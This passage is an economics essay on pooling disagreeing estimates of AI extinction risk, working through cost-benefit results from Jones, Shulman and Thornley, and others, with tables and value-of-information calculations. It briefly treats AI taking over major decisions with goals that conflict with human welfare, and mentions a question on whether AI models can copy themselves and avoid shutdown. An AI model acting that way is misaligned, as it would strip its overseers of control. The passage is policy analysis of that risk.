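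Expected-value reasoning alone doesn't support the arithmetic pool, though. The expected-value formula takes a probability as given, and the choice of pool still depends on why the forecasters disagree.

### How published studies use a risk figure

Most cost-benefit studies of AI risk don't pool estimates. They use a single figure that looks cautious, or calculate how high the risk must be for an action to be worthwhile.

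In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Jones uses a 1% extinction risk as a conservative baseline, though he cites the survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues, whose mean estimates were above 10%. US agencies value a life saved at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). Jones assumes that the risk arrives once, in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), he says that a 1% risk already supports economically large measures, so nobody has to believe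 in a 90% risk to want action.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They list measures that would cost the US less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that these would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is at least $646 billion.

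That last calculation doesn't use the 1.85%, because Shulman and Thornley, like Gowers in his estimate of eight million lives, need only the size of the reduction. But whether that reduction is plausible depends on the total risk, since 0.1 points is about a twentieth of 1.85% and half of 0.2%. If the measures remove a fixed twentieth of the total risk, they pay for themselves only when the risk per decade is above about 1.24%. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a cut of 0.5 points, which is 27% of 1.85%. If the measures remove that share instead, the threshold falls to about 0.23%. The choice of pooling rule changes whether the measures pay for themselves only if the two pooled estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

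Some thresholds are so high that the choice of pooling rule doesn't affect the decision. The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares never building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with launching it at once. It considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 if the launch succeeds. Launching then raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97%, and the pooled estimate from almost any survey is below that under either rule.

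The choice of pooling rule matters again when launch can be delayed. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the paper's recommended delay is zero when the initial risk is 1% and 15.5 years when it is 95%. If those two estimates get equal weight, the delay under the same model is about 9 years with the arithmetic pool (48%) and 4.7 years with the geometric pool (30%). The 9-year delay is correct under the mixture model, because the expected lifespan for any given delay is linear in the initial risk.

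Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, decline to choose a probability because published estimates vary so widely. They ask how much risk a planner acting for everyone would accept in exchange for faster growth, and conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe warrants substantial spending on safety. Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister, argued similarly in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He concedes that nobody can specify these probabilities as an insurer would, but argues that without cost-benefit analysis, governments would have no disciplined way to weigh the loss.

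### Jones's result with a low and a high pool

With Jones's baseline assumptions, his condition for the best share of GDP, $x$, reduces to

$$e^{6.93x}=423\,\delta_0\,(1-x)^2$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything. The left side rises with spending because each further dollar removes less risk. The right side falls because people value their remaining income more as they give up more of it. If $\delta_0$ is below about 0.24%, the best amount to spend is zero.

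| Risk without spending | Source of the figure | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | the lower of Ord's two experts | 0% |
| 0.45% | tournament, geometric pool | 7% |
| 1% | Jones's baseline | 15.8% |
| 1.04% | Ord's experts, geometric pool | 16% |
| 4.1% to 7.7% | tournament, arithmetic pool | 31% to 37% |
| 5.05% | Ord's experts, arithmetic pool | 33% |
| 10% | the higher of Ord's two experts | 40% |

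The tournament's figures cover the period to 2100 and Jones's covers about a decade, so those rows show only how sensitive the result is. Switching the tournament's pool from geometric to arithmetic multiplies the risk by 9 to 17 but the budget by only four or five. At $85,000 of output per person, the budget rises from about $6,000 to at least $26,000 per person per year. Either budget is far more than any country spends.

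In Jones's model, the benefit of a given budget is proportional to the risk, so someone who thinks Ord's two experts are equally likely to be right should choose the budget for their average risk of 5.05%, which is 33% of GDP. Averaging the experts' budgets, 40% for the higher expert and nothing for the lower, gives only 20%. That is too little if the higher expert is right, and the loss from underspending in that case is greater than the waste if the lower expert is right.

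The same distinction affects the 8% of GDP quoted in Leigh's lecture, which is about half of what Jones's central assumptions imply. The figure comes from 10 million simulations that Jones ran with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the simulations. That average assumes planners know which simulated world they are in, but a real planner has to choose one budget for all of them without knowing.

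### When a programme's effect depends on who is right

Even the correct average risk can produce a badly wrong estimate of a programme's effect. Suppose two equally likely worldviews put the risk at 20% and 0.1%, and a safety-testing programme would remove a twentieth of the risk under the first and half under the second. This pattern is plausible. If the risk is high because advanced AI is very hard to control, testing may achieve little, but if ordinary engineering is nearly enough, testing may catch many of the remaining failures.

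The expected reduction is the average of the two reductions:

$$\frac{20\%\times\frac{1}{20}+0.1\%\times\frac12}{2}=\frac{1\%+0.05\%}{2}\approx 0.53\%$$

An analyst who first averages the risks (10.05%) and the effects (27.5%) and then multiplies them gets 2.8 percentage points, more than five times the correct figure. The error is the covariance that appeared in the chains of conditional steps, but here it is negative because the programme works worst where the risk is highest.

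The geometric pool of the two risks is 1.6%, and multiplying that by 27.5% gives 0.43 points. This is closer to the true reduction, but only by luck. If the programme instead removed half of the risk under the first worldview and a twentieth under the second, the true reduction would be 5 points, but the arithmetic calculation would still give 2.8 and the geometric one 0.43.

The mistake can also reverse a ranking. A second programme that removes a tenth of the risk under either worldview reduces risk by 1 point, almost twice as much as the testing programme. Multiplying averages makes the testing programme look almost three times as effective as the second.

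Jones's simulations sample the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending independently. If spending is least effective when the risk is greatest, a given budget buys less safety than the simulations suggest.

The benefits a policy gives up can also depend on the worldview. Growiec and Prettner build p(doom) from four probabilities: that AI able to do all human work arrives, that it takes over major decisions, that its goals then conflict with human welfare, and that it can't correct its goals if they go wrong later. They stress that their numbers are only illustrations. Setting all four to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%. Setting them to 100%, 80%, 10% and 10% gives 15%. The two figures are close, but the chance that AI takes over and remains beneficial is 6% in the first case and 65% in the second. A permanent ban would remove the danger in both cases, but in the second it would also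 give up a likely and enormous benefit. A government given only a pooled p(doom) of 17% couldn't determine which case it was in.

### Can a few alarmed people set policy?

In the earlier group of 100, 99 people put the risk at 0.01% and one puts it at 90%. In Jones's model, each of the 99 would spend nothing, but at the group's arithmetic pool of 0.91%, spending would be 15% of GDP a year. It seems wrong that one person in a hundred could commit the group to that much spending.

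Critics of the surveys think this is a real problem. The economist Danial Lashkari collects some of their complaints in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, his comments on Jones's paper. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt says that people committed to the idea of existential risk funded, phrased and analyzed the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific association for AI, says many of its questions are written from the perspective of people who already expect disaster.

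One reply is that the alarmed person's influence comes from the weight. A weight of 1% means a 1% chance that the person is right, and a 1% chance of a 90% risk of extinction would be worth a great deal of money to avoid. Anyone who finds the 15% absurd presumably thinks the person is much less likely to be right. If that chance is below about 1 in 400, the best budget in Jones's model is zero. Arguing openly for such a weight is better than changing the formula to get the same result.

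Ord's gamble provides another reply, because it shows that geometric pooling lets one person with an extremely low estimate block an action, however large the prize. Arithmetic pooling also gives hopeful minorities the same influence as alarmed ones. If one person in a hundred expects AI to extend lives from 40 more years to 1,400, and the rest expect no gain, the average expected gain is almost 14 years per person, which is a strong reason to build it.

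The result also depends on what the calculation counts. If it includes all the people who might ever live, the stakes are so large that even a tiny probability can dominate policy. Shulman and Thornley reject such a policy for democratic governments because it would impose extreme costs that most citizens wouldn't accept. They count only what people will pay for their own safety, which limits how much spending any worldview can justify. At their most conservative valuation, if a worldview has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, even a programme that would avert a catastrophe that is otherwise certain under that worldview is worth at most about $650 million.

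These replies don't help when the high answer is careless. Ord's figure of one in 10 trillion comes from an example about a holiday rental. One surveyor gives that as the chance that the building will collapse tonight, and another says 50%. Ord wouldn't stay there, but another commenter would, because rented buildings almost never collapse and the surveyor who says 50% is probably confused or joking. That reasoning is sensible for buildings because records show how often they collapse. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, so an analyst can't dismiss a high estimate on those grounds.

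The objection is therefore stronger against weighting all survey respondents equally than against averaging probabilities. Some alternatives would give alarmed respondents more influence. Lashkari raises one, ambiguity aversion, which means choosing the action that does best under the worst probability in a plausible range. With a range of 0.1% to 10%, a government following this rule in Jones's model would act on 10% and spend 40% of GDP, however few people gave that estimate.

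### Finding out before spending

Froolow compares the problem to buying a house that has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then mentions that the chance is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and about 1% for all others. The owner should replace the wiring or sell if the bad electrician wired the house, and do almost nothing otherwise, so the first step is to find out who did the wiring.

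The value of such information is how much it improves the expected result when the decision can depend on it. In Ord's example, someone who doesn't know which expert is right takes the gamble, worth an expected 25.25, over the sure 10. Someone who could find out would take the gamble if the probability was 10%, for an expected 50, and the sure 10 if it was 0.1%. These two results average 30, so the information is worth up to 4.75.

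The same calculation works for the testing programme. At Shulman and Thornley's rate of $646 billion for each 0.1 points, the programme is worth about $6.5 trillion under the first worldview and $0.3 trillion under the second. If it costs $2 trillion, funding it without knowing which worldview is right has an expected net benefit of $1.4 trillion. Finding out before deciding would raise that to $2.2 trillion, because the government would not fund the programme if the second worldview were correct. A conclusive answer would therefore be worth about $840 billion, more than twice the cost of Shulman and Thornley's entire list of measures.

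Real evidence is rarely conclusive, and evidence that can't change a decision has no value to the person making it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* includes a METR question on whether AI models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If the answer were no, the weight on the first worldview would fall only from 50% to 43%, and the programme would still be worth almost $3 trillion. A government facing a cost of $2 trillion would fund it after either answer, so it has no reason to wait. If the programme cost $3 trillion, the government would narrowly decide against funding it after a no, but the expected saving is only about $28 billion.

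Waiting is also risky, because a catastrophe could happen first or the programme could start too late to work fully. If the delay reduced the $2 trillion programme's effect by a quarter, the loss would cancel nearly all the benefit of even a conclusive answer. A funder can often avoid choosing between acting and waiting by starting the cheapest measures at once while paying for research into the disagreement.
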